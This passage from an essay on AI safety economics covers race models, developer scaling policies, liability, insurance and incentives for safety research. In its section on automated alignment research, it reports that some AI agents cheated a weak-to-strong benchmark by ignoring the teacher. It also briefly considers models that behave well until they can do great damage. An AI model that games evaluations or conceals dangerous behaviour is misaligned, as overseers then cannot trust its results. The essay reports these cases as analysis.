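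People seem to behave roughly as these models assume, at least in a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company's board may be more cautious than a player in an experiment, or less cautious if it expects the company to go bankrupt by coming second.

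Armstrong and colleagues assume that less safety always means more speed. This assumption is reasonable for a month of testing that delays a release, but less so for work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which customers would pay for anyway.

### Cheap computing power and the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues allow for both kinds of safety work. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. The safety tax is the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. If the tax is high, each improvement in performance makes the system considerably harder to keep safe.

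Suppose that performance rises with the square root of the computing power a developer spends on it, and that

safety = √(computing power spent on safety) ÷ performance^t,

where safety means the odds against a disaster and t measures how steep the tax is. If t is 2 and developers double their spending on both, performance rises by 41 percent and safety falls by 29 percent. If t is 0.5, the same doubling raises safety by 19 percent. Between identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore reduces safety when t is above 1 and increases it when t is below 1.

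The same parameter also affects whether a closer race is dangerous. When the tax is high, helping the weaker developer catch up encourages both to neglect safety, so it is safer to help the leader. When the tax is low and any developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one can make everyone safer, because a developer that has fallen far behind is the most tempted to neglect safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better even when the tax is low, unless higher performance makes safety much easier to achieve.

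A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because nobody else can compete and the winner is free to be careful. But a moderate subsidy often makes matters worse, even when the recipient takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals. This complicates the common argument that a careful company does good simply by competing at the frontier, because its presence may pressure others to hurry, and its own care has to outweigh that effect. Jensen and colleagues found these results by computing many examples, not by proving them, so the results may not hold for every combination of assumptions.

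### Why one company's restraint achieves little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff", which runs from the automation of machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hope to gain. When a lab speeds up, it counts only its own share of that loss, much like an owner with a k below 1. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

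In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending that maximised the labs' joint gains would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4 percent. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs move at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does and that safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If researchers learned little in the extra time, slowing down could add danger by leaving risky systems in use for longer.

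Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Auditors might push labs to do more safety work. In the model, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. But each lab still gains as much as before from going faster, so the race continues.

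### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have written this reasoning into their own policies. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

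Anthropic's commitment is close to the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut safety is strongest. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, and an outsider could rarely prove it wrong.

The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone loses its influence and leaves less careful ones to set the pace. Gan's results partly support this, since one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But it still has some effect in the calibrated model, where rivals slow down a little too, though Gan notes that their response depends on how the prize is divided.

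The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI made the public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend largely on its own assessment, and the last would be easy to meet if the other developer had almost no safeguards.

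The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to provide them. The clause makes much less sense for accidents. If two developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one loses control is 9.75 percent, so the second developer adds almost as much risk as the first.

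Clauses like these could also spread a lapse through the industry. One company's risky release would give a second company grounds to relax its safeguards, and the second's release might then do the same for a third. A promise to match a rival's restraint would have the opposite effect, but only if each company could see what the others were doing before release.

### Calls to slow down together

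In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that kind of coordination in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

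The companies made firm promises about evaluators but none about speed. The race models would predict this, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 in response to its own incidents, not under an agreement with competitors.

A limit on speed might be easier to enforce than a duty to test carefully, because an inspector can count chips and measure how much power a data centre uses. It would still leave room for quality shading. A company told to spend no more than a fifth of its computing power on capability research could relabel some of that research as safety work or customer service improvements. To detect this, the inspector would have to know what the chips were computing as well as how many there were.

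### Who gains from a slowdown

Calls for restraint from the largest companies naturally arouse suspicion. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers lose and the companies gain. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models. A slowdown could also preserve the leaders' position, and expensive safety requirements could keep new companies out.

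Laufer and colleagues offer a more benign reason for companies to want regulation: it lets them rely on promises they could not otherwise trust. In their example, both companies earn more under the stricter rules and the product is twice as safe. Higher profits for the companies that asked for a rule therefore do not prove that the rule is bad. But their example has no smaller competitor that the rule might exclude, so it does not address that part of the complaint.

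The disagreement is sharper in the race models, where having fewer competitors is usually an advantage. In the 1997 paper's case of perfect competition, many suppliers are needed to protect customers from poor quality. A policy that leaves three developers instead of ten might reduce the danger to the public while giving customers worse products at higher prices. Which effect matters more depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and frontier companies have much of the relevant knowledge but also an interest in the answer.

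A proposal's terms are better evidence of whether it could be used against competitors than its sponsors' motives are. A licence with a high fixed cost is easy to use against a start-up, while a limit that binds only the largest developers, such as the Illinois audit requirement, is hard to use that way. In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, because none could get ahead. The leaders would then lose their advantage. In practice, publication would be late and incomplete, and would also help foreign rivals and criminals, so a company can have good reasons to oppose it. But the leading companies benefit more from a slowdown that preserves their lead than from one that doesn't, even if both make the public equally safe.

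## Liability and insurance as checks on cutting safety

Tort law determines when a person harmed by an AI model can recover her losses from whoever caused the harm, even if the two had no contract or other dealings. It can therefore raise k, the share of the damage that an owner bears, when the victims are strangers, whom reputation protects least because they have no subscription to cancel. A contract for safety has to describe the developer's work in advance, while a court considers harm that has already happened, and a death or a wrecked computer network is much easier to prove than superficial testing.

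### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, the other main rule, they pay only if the victim proves they took less care than the court requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the rules in a simple model. An injurer spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer chooses that level because he pays for both the care and the harm. Under negligence he also chooses it, provided that the court sets its standard there, because taking less care would make him liable for the harm.

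Under strict liability, a court only has to observe the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine how much care the injurer should have taken and how much he took. If the court cannot observe some part of his care, such as how often a driver checks his mirror, it cannot include that part in the negligence standard. Shavell shows that the injurer then neglects that part under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

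Suppose an accident would cost outsiders 1,000, and a developer that does nothing has a 4 percent chance of causing one. Running a set of named tests costs 5 and reduces the chance to 2 percent. Following up the odd results costs another 5 and reduces it to 1 percent, but no court can tell whether the developer did this properly. The cost to society, including the expected harm, is 40 with no care, 25 with the tests alone and 20 with both. Under a negligence rule, the developer runs only the tests, because they meet the standard and it will then owe nothing. A strictly liable developer does both, because it must pay for any harm it causes.

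Negligence liability also fails to discourage activities that remain dangerous when done carefully. If the model earns 12 before these costs, society is better off without it, since even the safest version costs 20. Under negligence the developer still releases it, because the developer bears only 5 of that cost. Under strict liability the developer would bear all 20, so it would not release the model.

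That result changes if other people benefit from the model in ways the developer cannot charge for. With outside benefits of 15, the model is worth releasing, but a strictly liable developer still compares its own benefit of 12 with the cost of 20 and keeps the model off the market. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence. It argues that negligence is more sensitive than strict liability to the benefits that a risky activity brings to others, and flexible enough for models with so many uses.

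American courts usually apply a negligence rule and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, explains that the negligence rule makes it hard to sue an AI developer. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the model does not count. Weil proposes that courts or legislatures extend strict liability to AI systems that developers cannot predict or control.

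A court still has some advantages over the auditors under the Illinois law. It knows which fault did the damage, and it can compel the company to hand over internal messages and its engineers to testify under oath. If a manager refused to pay to investigate three strange test runs, and the model later did what those runs had suggested it might do, a jury might well find the company negligent. But the jury also knows what happened afterward, and hindsight can make an ambiguous warning look clearer than it was.

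Ramakrishnan proposes a way around the problem of proof that does not impose strict liability. If a model does something that would closely resemble a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people can expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In the July breach, Hugging Face would not have had to find out which filter OpenAI had neglected. The proposal would help most where the model's own conduct is plainly wrong, and less where a model gave a criminal accurate information that he then misused.

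### Proving who caused the harm

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases. This seems right when a model breaks into a company's computers from its developer's own network. It is much less clear when a criminal used several models, or when somebody stole and altered the model.

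The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced a law that prevents anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from escaping liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, though victims must still prove the rest of their case.

The best-known suits so far concern harm to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on how much care a chatbot developer owes its users. Two suits filed in California later in 2025, *Raine* and *Shamblin*, allege that OpenAI is responsible for the deaths of two ChatGPT users, a sixteen-year-old and a young man.

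In such cases the chat logs usually establish which model was involved, and the parties dispute whether the conversations caused the death and whether the company should have prevented it. The suits give developers a reason to make chatbots safer for vulnerable users. But they are a poor guide to how a court would treat harm to thousands of strangers, where the main dispute may be over the link to any one model.

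Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would shield developers from suits over mistakes by professionals such as doctors who use their AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

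### Harm too large to pay for

Even if a victim can prove their case, the company may be unable to pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

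Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the developer can pay at most $100 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that a court would hold it liable. A precaution that reduces the yearly risk of disaster from 2 to 1 percent is worth $10 billion a year to society (1 percent of $1 trillion), but only $0.5 billion to the developer (1 percent of half of $100 billion). Liability therefore makes the developer bear only 5 percent of the expected harm (k = 0.05), so it will take this kind of precaution only if the precaution prevents at least twenty times as much harm as it costs.

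Even if better proof made the court certain to hold the developer liable, the precaution would be worth only $1 billion to the developer, a tenth of its value to society. The developer has even less incentive to limit the size of a disaster. A way of shutting a model down quickly might reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. At a risk of 2 percent, that would be worth $16 billion a year to society but nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt in either case. Weil writes in Noema that a company in this position "has no further reason to care" about making the harm larger.

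For the biggest developers, $100 billion may be too low. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The incentive depends on everything the owners could lose, including future profits that would never reach the victims. If the owners stood to lose the full $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $5 billion to them even if they had a 50% chance of escaping liability. However, a smaller developer could do just as much harm with far less to lose. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that companies can also shield assets from liability, for example by putting a risky activity in a subsidiary that owns very little.

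Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does. A strictly liable developer that takes the precaution still faces a 1 percent risk of having to pay, while under negligence it is no longer liable. In the example, avoiding the whole 2 percent risk is worth $1 billion to the developer, twice as much as it gains from the precaution under strict liability. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company with limited assets will likewise often take proper care under negligence when it would not under strict liability. But negligence provides this added incentive only for precautions that a court can recognise and check.

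*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money instead of effort. A company that may go bankrupt effectively pays less for care, because the money it spends on care is no longer there for victims to claim. Shavell observes that this effect matters less when harm is less likely. For a disaster with a 1 or 2 percent chance per year, the discount is tiny, so his original ranking is probably the better guide to catastrophic AI risk.

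### Charging for disasters before they happen

No one can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk beforehand. When a model causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the accident revealed.

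In the example, with liability now certain, the expected harm is $20 billion a year. The developer's assets cover only $2 billion of that, which leaves $18 billion uncovered. If smaller accidents of the same kind happen every other year on average, adding $36 billion in punitive damages for each would make up the difference. A precaution that halved the frequency of both the small accidents and the disaster would then save the developer $9 billion a year in punitive damages and $1 billion a year in expected liability for the disaster, which together equal the precaution's $10 billion annual value to society.

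The same arithmetic shows that the proposal fails if small accidents are too rare. If one happens only every twenty years, the punitive damages would have to be $360 billion each time, more than the developer can pay. Weil concedes in the comments on his summary that the proposal would not work very well if company leaders expected such warnings to be rare. There might be no warning if an AI behaved well until it could do great damage.

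Weil also acknowledges that a developer could eliminate the warnings without removing much of the danger, for example by training a model to avoid the small intrusions that lead to lawsuits while leaving its behaviour in a serious crisis unchanged. He would therefore impose the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This is sound in principle, but a court would have to estimate how the probabilities of the two move together when nobody has measured either, which is harder than verifying whether the developer took care.

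American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to allow such awards. A statute could also establish the rule before the first accident, which matters if AI develops faster than cases move through the courts.

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. Larger awards would discourage them further. An engineer's memo about strange test results could become the victim's best evidence of negligence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the engineer not write it. Strict liability should weaken this motive, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the risk, and knowing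 might help it prevent the accident. But a developer facing $36 billion in liability for a single small accident would still have a strong reason to keep it quiet.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much to expect from the courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to an article by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues that treated liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan has since called for rules that let government bodies or neutral experts check whether developers are investigating and reducing risks. Ramakrishnan's position seems stronger for catastrophic harm, because Weil's remedy depends on informative small accidents. Weil's approach is more useful where those accidents are frequent, as they may be in hacking.

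### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Compulsory insurance deals with the judgment-proof problem more directly, because the developer pays a premium every year whether or not a disaster happens. It has to be compulsory because a risk-neutral company with too few assets will not choose to buy full cover when much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

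The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. The table applies Shavell's reasoning to the same example, assuming that the developer is certain to be held liable and that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. It shows how much the precaution that reduces the risk from 2 to 1 percent is worth to the developer each year.

| Insurance cover | Insurer can see the precaution | Insurer cannot see it |
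|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $5.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0 |

If the developer is fully insured and the insurer can see whether it takes the precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the developer gains exactly what society gains. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer took the precaution, the premium stays the same and the insurer pays for any disaster, so the developer has no financial reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Partial cover from an insurer that cannot tell slightly reduces the incentive, because the developer has already spent $10 billion of its assets on the premium and has less left to lose.

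Shavell gives the training of a nuclear plant's operators as an example of care that an insurer may fail to see. Insurers may also fail to see much alignment and security work, such as responding to alarms.

Even so, an insurer has an important advantage over a court, because it can act on what it sees without proving it to anyone. If its experts visit a developer and conclude that the testing is superficial, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy before anything has gone wrong. In the language of incomplete contracts, premiums can respond to quality that is observable but not verifiable. But if the insurer refuses to pay a claim because the developer broke the policy's conditions, it may have to prove the breach in court.

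Insurers, however, must be motivated to check their customers' safety practices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent them.

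Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risk, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer would have no rivals, so it could charge for risk without losing business. Each developer would also have a reason to object if another's carelessness raised its own premiums. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone. One obstacle is that effective inspection would give an insurer partly owned by a developer's rivals access to that developer's secrets. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the business, although the company did not fund the research.

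Nobody could insure the whole of a $1 trillion disaster, so an insurer would have its own version of the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that can pay at most $50 billion has no reason to treat a $1 trillion disaster differently from a $50 billion one. Shavell also warns that requiring insurance can shut out companies that ought to operate but cannot afford the premium, which in AI would probably mean the smaller developers.

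Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Late in 2025, several large insurers also asked state regulators to approve exclusions of their own. Specialised cover is still on sale, so a business may be able to buy back some of what it has lost. Trout notes that ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks anyway. A developer without cover still has its own assets at risk, but it has no insurer asking how it runs its tests.

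According to Harvard College (2026), the framework Weil presented there in February also included an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. His summary describes the insurer as a more cautious decision-maker, since a company could train or release a model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the company could afford. This would give an outsider part of the owner's right to decide about release, which neither the European code nor the Illinois audit does.

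### Legal protection for certified developers

A rival approach rewards developers with relief from liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over harm from users misusing their models. The private bodies would compete, with different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government would oversee them to prevent a race to the bottom.

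Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to keep up with AI. He proposes certifying whole companies instead of individual models, so that the certifier could examine their research practices and internal use of AI. A certifier with continuing access might notice superficial testing that a court would learn about only after an accident, if at all.

The 1997 model shows a drawback of exchanging legal protection for certification. Liability, despite its faults, makes developers pay something for any carelessness that leads to provable harm. A certified developer must meet specific requirements but no longer pays for harm from misuse, so it has less reason to take precautions the certifier does not check. If liability already makes the developer bear only 5 percent of the damage, the public gives up little and could gain a lot from competent inspection. The public would give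 up a good deal more if victims could easily prove their losses and the company could easily pay. Legal protection is therefore easiest to justify for catastrophic misuse and hardest to justify for the moderate harms that courts handle well. It would not cover accidents such as the July breach, which involved no misuse by a customer.

Developers would choose who inspects them, as with the Illinois auditors, so a strict certifier could lose clients to a lenient one that offers the same protection. Ball's proposal relies on government oversight to prevent this, but the government would have to recognise lax certification.

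California considered a similar exchange and then dropped most of it. *SB 813* (2026), from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, as the source of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for a developer whose model had a certificate when the injury occurred. The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim produced enough evidence to overcome that assumption.

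The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such presumption and no immunity. The law directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself create liability.

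Lawyers mostly agree on what the clause rules out, but its positive effect is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer might pay for an audit hoping for a better defence, while a victim could still argue that the auditors missed the fault that hurt her. The clause gives up much less than the early bill would have, but it also gives developers less reason to take part.

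The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The agency had until 2028 to set its criteria for the verification organisations, but Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027 in an executive order signed on 18 September. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing these organisations inside frontier companies and having them independently check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

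## The private owner's advantage in inventing better safety methods

Audits, lawsuits and insurance premiums can push a developer to do more of the known safety work, but they are less likely to produce new methods. In the 1997 model, a private owner keeps half the value of a quality innovation, while a replaceable public manager keeps less. A government that took over AI companies to stop them cutting safety might therefore get more careful testing but fewer new safety methods.

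Shleifer bases his general case for private ownership on this difference. He cites the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1907 that a government could print a good edition of Shakespeare's works but could not have got them written. Shleifer calls the case for government provision "extremely far-fetched" where innovation is crucial. His evidence includes Russian shops that improved after privatisation and private airlines whose productivity grew faster than that of state airlines.

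Alignment seems to fit this argument, since nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable model reliable, and a better method could achieve more than any amount of extra testing. But the shops and airlines sold their improvements to the people who benefited from them, and an AI developer can do this with only some safety methods.

### Human-feedback training

In human-feedback training, people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes this as the main method for aligning language models with human preferences.

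Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly out of concern about safety. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model was about a hundred times smaller. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year. By then, research that began partly as safety work had become a very valuable product improvement.

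This history supports Shleifer only in part. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, and Shleifer argues that non-profits can do better than companies or governments where the profit motive would damage quality. The commercial incentive mattered more in 2022, when OpenAI was turning the idea into a product.

Customers also paid for a more helpful model, which is not necessarily a safe one. *Security practices in AI development* points out that human-feedback training adapts a model to people's preferences without guaranteeing safety. To guarantee safety, the training would have to remove every unsafe ability the model had already learned, and the second model would have to judge unfamiliar situations as people would.

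*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned, and that developers can now use models to monitor other models. But the author thinks alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs illustrate the author's intuitions and are not based on data.

### Automated alignment researchers

Companies are now trying to automate the invention of safety methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of its model Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached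 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. However, the copies' best method produced no statistically significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models, and some copies cheated, for example by finding a way to ignore the teacher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set similar agents to work on ten known faults in small models. The agents' best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On the seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher's time.

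A developer could sell much of the improvement in safety, because customers dislike a model that invents facts, hides its uncertainty, leaks private information or obeys instructions hidden in a document. Customers have less reason to pay for resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with something harmful, because the victims are usually other people.

Chen and colleagues also note that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one. The agents then have nothing to improve. Unfamiliar failures may include the most dangerous ones, and a company would find it hard to automate work on them or to sell the result.

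### Benefits that customers do not pay for

The government in the 1997 model pays for an improvement no matter who benefits. AI developers generally have no such buyer and depend on their customers. Suppose, in an extension that is not in the paper, that customers would pay for a share s of a method's total benefit. If the developer bargains with them and keeps half of that share, it receives s/2 of the total benefit. A public manager receives λ/2, assuming a benevolent employer who cares about customers and non-customers alike. The private owner then has the stronger incentive only if s is greater than λ.

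In the worked example, where λ is 0.5, the private owner's quality work produced a gain of 4 and the public manager's a gain of 2. If customers would pay for only half of the benefit (s = 0.5), the private owner's gain drops to 2, the same as the public manager's. If they would pay for a tenth, it drops to 0.4. Competition for well-informed customers could let the developer keep everything they would pay, and s would then only have to exceed 0.25 for the private owner to gain more than the public manager. For a method that only lowers catastrophic risk, s is close to zero. Liability and reputation still give the developer some reason to invent such a method, but only to the extent that it expects to bear the cost of a catastrophe.

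A government could restore the private owner's advantage by paying developers for the benefit their safety methods bring to others. In Chen and colleagues' study, a separate evaluator scored the agents' methods on tests the agents never saw, which suggests how this might work for measurable faults. The government could run a similar contest and pay any developer whose method passed, but it could not do this for faults that nobody knows how to test for.

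Whether a developer adopts a safety method depends on what it costs to use as well as the revenue it brings in. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to add and barely reduce a model's general abilities. Its technique adds synthetic data to a model's training data and needs no new algorithm. A company might use such a method even if customers valued it only slightly, but it would need customers willing to pay for a method that made its model much slower.

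Developers have even less incentive to invent safety methods that competitors can copy. The public gains most from a safety method when every developer uses it, but the inventor may earn most by being the only one able to use it. Anthropic nevertheless published the code for both of its studies. It may have wanted to attract researchers, or its managers may care about safety at other companies. Publishing experiments on small models also reveals less than publishing how the company trains its best one.

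The agents in the August study relied heavily on other people's publications. Of the methods they proposed against power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, mostly in a form that researchers at Stanford University had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in a trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap, down from 29.4 percent. This was a single run, so the exact difference means little.

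Trout expects companies to do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay the costs up front while much of the benefit goes to others. He considers public grants essential and thinks an insurer owned jointly by the developers could also fund research for all of them. Companies may have even less reason to look for faults than to fix them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly studying or publicising problems that would hurt sales.

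### Would a public laboratory do better?

The comparison also depends on how weak a public manager's incentives are. Hart and colleagues assume that he is easier to replace than a private owner. Eggleston (2008), in *Soft budget constraints and the property rights theory of ownership*, instead explains that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights and so face softer budgets.

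In *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, Maskin defines a soft budget as one the funder cannot hold to, so the enterprise later extracts more money than would have seemed efficient at the start. Suppose a public laboratory gets 100 for a project worth 120, spends it all and needs another 40 to finish. The government would never have approved a total of 140, but the first 100 has already been spent, so paying 40 for something worth 120 now makes sense. A manager who expects the extra money has little reason to economise.

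A soft budget has an advantage for safety work, because a manager who can get more money is less tempted to skip a test. By contrast, OpenAI executives refused the alignment team's requests for extra chips. Private developers may also have soft budgets, if investors or governments would rescue them from failure.

It is less clear whether λ is low for AI researchers. Alignment researchers are scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. But λ measures how much of an idea's value is lost without the person who had it, and colleagues can often run a new training method from its code. A researcher who is hard to recruit could therefore still have a low λ once she has written her method down. λ would be higher for judgement she cannot write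 down, such as knowing which strange test result to take seriously.

Inventors at private companies are usually employees too. If a company keeps half the value of a method and the researcher gets half of the company's share, she receives a quarter of the value, the same as a public manager with a λ of 0.5. Shares in a fast-growing company can still make her much richer than a civil servant, so a public laboratory might struggle to hire her.

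Having several private employers also lets researchers take their work elsewhere when one employer doesn't support it. Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI lacked computing power, and he later co-authored Anthropic's study of the same general problem. If there had been only a single public laboratory, he might have had nowhere else to take the research. A government could get some of this benefit by funding several competing laboratories.

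Automating research may make personal incentives less important. An AI agent does not need a share of the profits to work hard, so research depends more on who pays for the computing power and chooses the problems. A public body could do both, though it would probably have to rent the best agents from the companies whose methods it was trying to improve on.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, shows that the public sector can produce useful safety work. It hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research, and it wrote Inspect, free software for testing models. Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their results, runs on Inspect. Testing tools benefit everyone, but few companies could sell them, so they fit the case where s is low. But the institute does not train frontier models, so its record is weak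 evidence about whether a public owner of such models would invent better ways to align them.

### Weapons, armed forces and foreign policy

Hart and colleagues recommend private production of weapons but public control of armed forces and foreign policy. Frontier AI has features of all three.

| Feature of frontier AI | Closest comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing faults that tests can measure | Weapons design | The buyer can specify performance, and innovation matters |
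| Keeping model weights secret | Weapons design | A contractor may spend too little on secrecy |
| Responding to an ambiguous warning | Armed forces | Waiting for proof may take too long |
| Changing which risks are acceptable | Foreign policy | The government cannot settle its wishes in advance |

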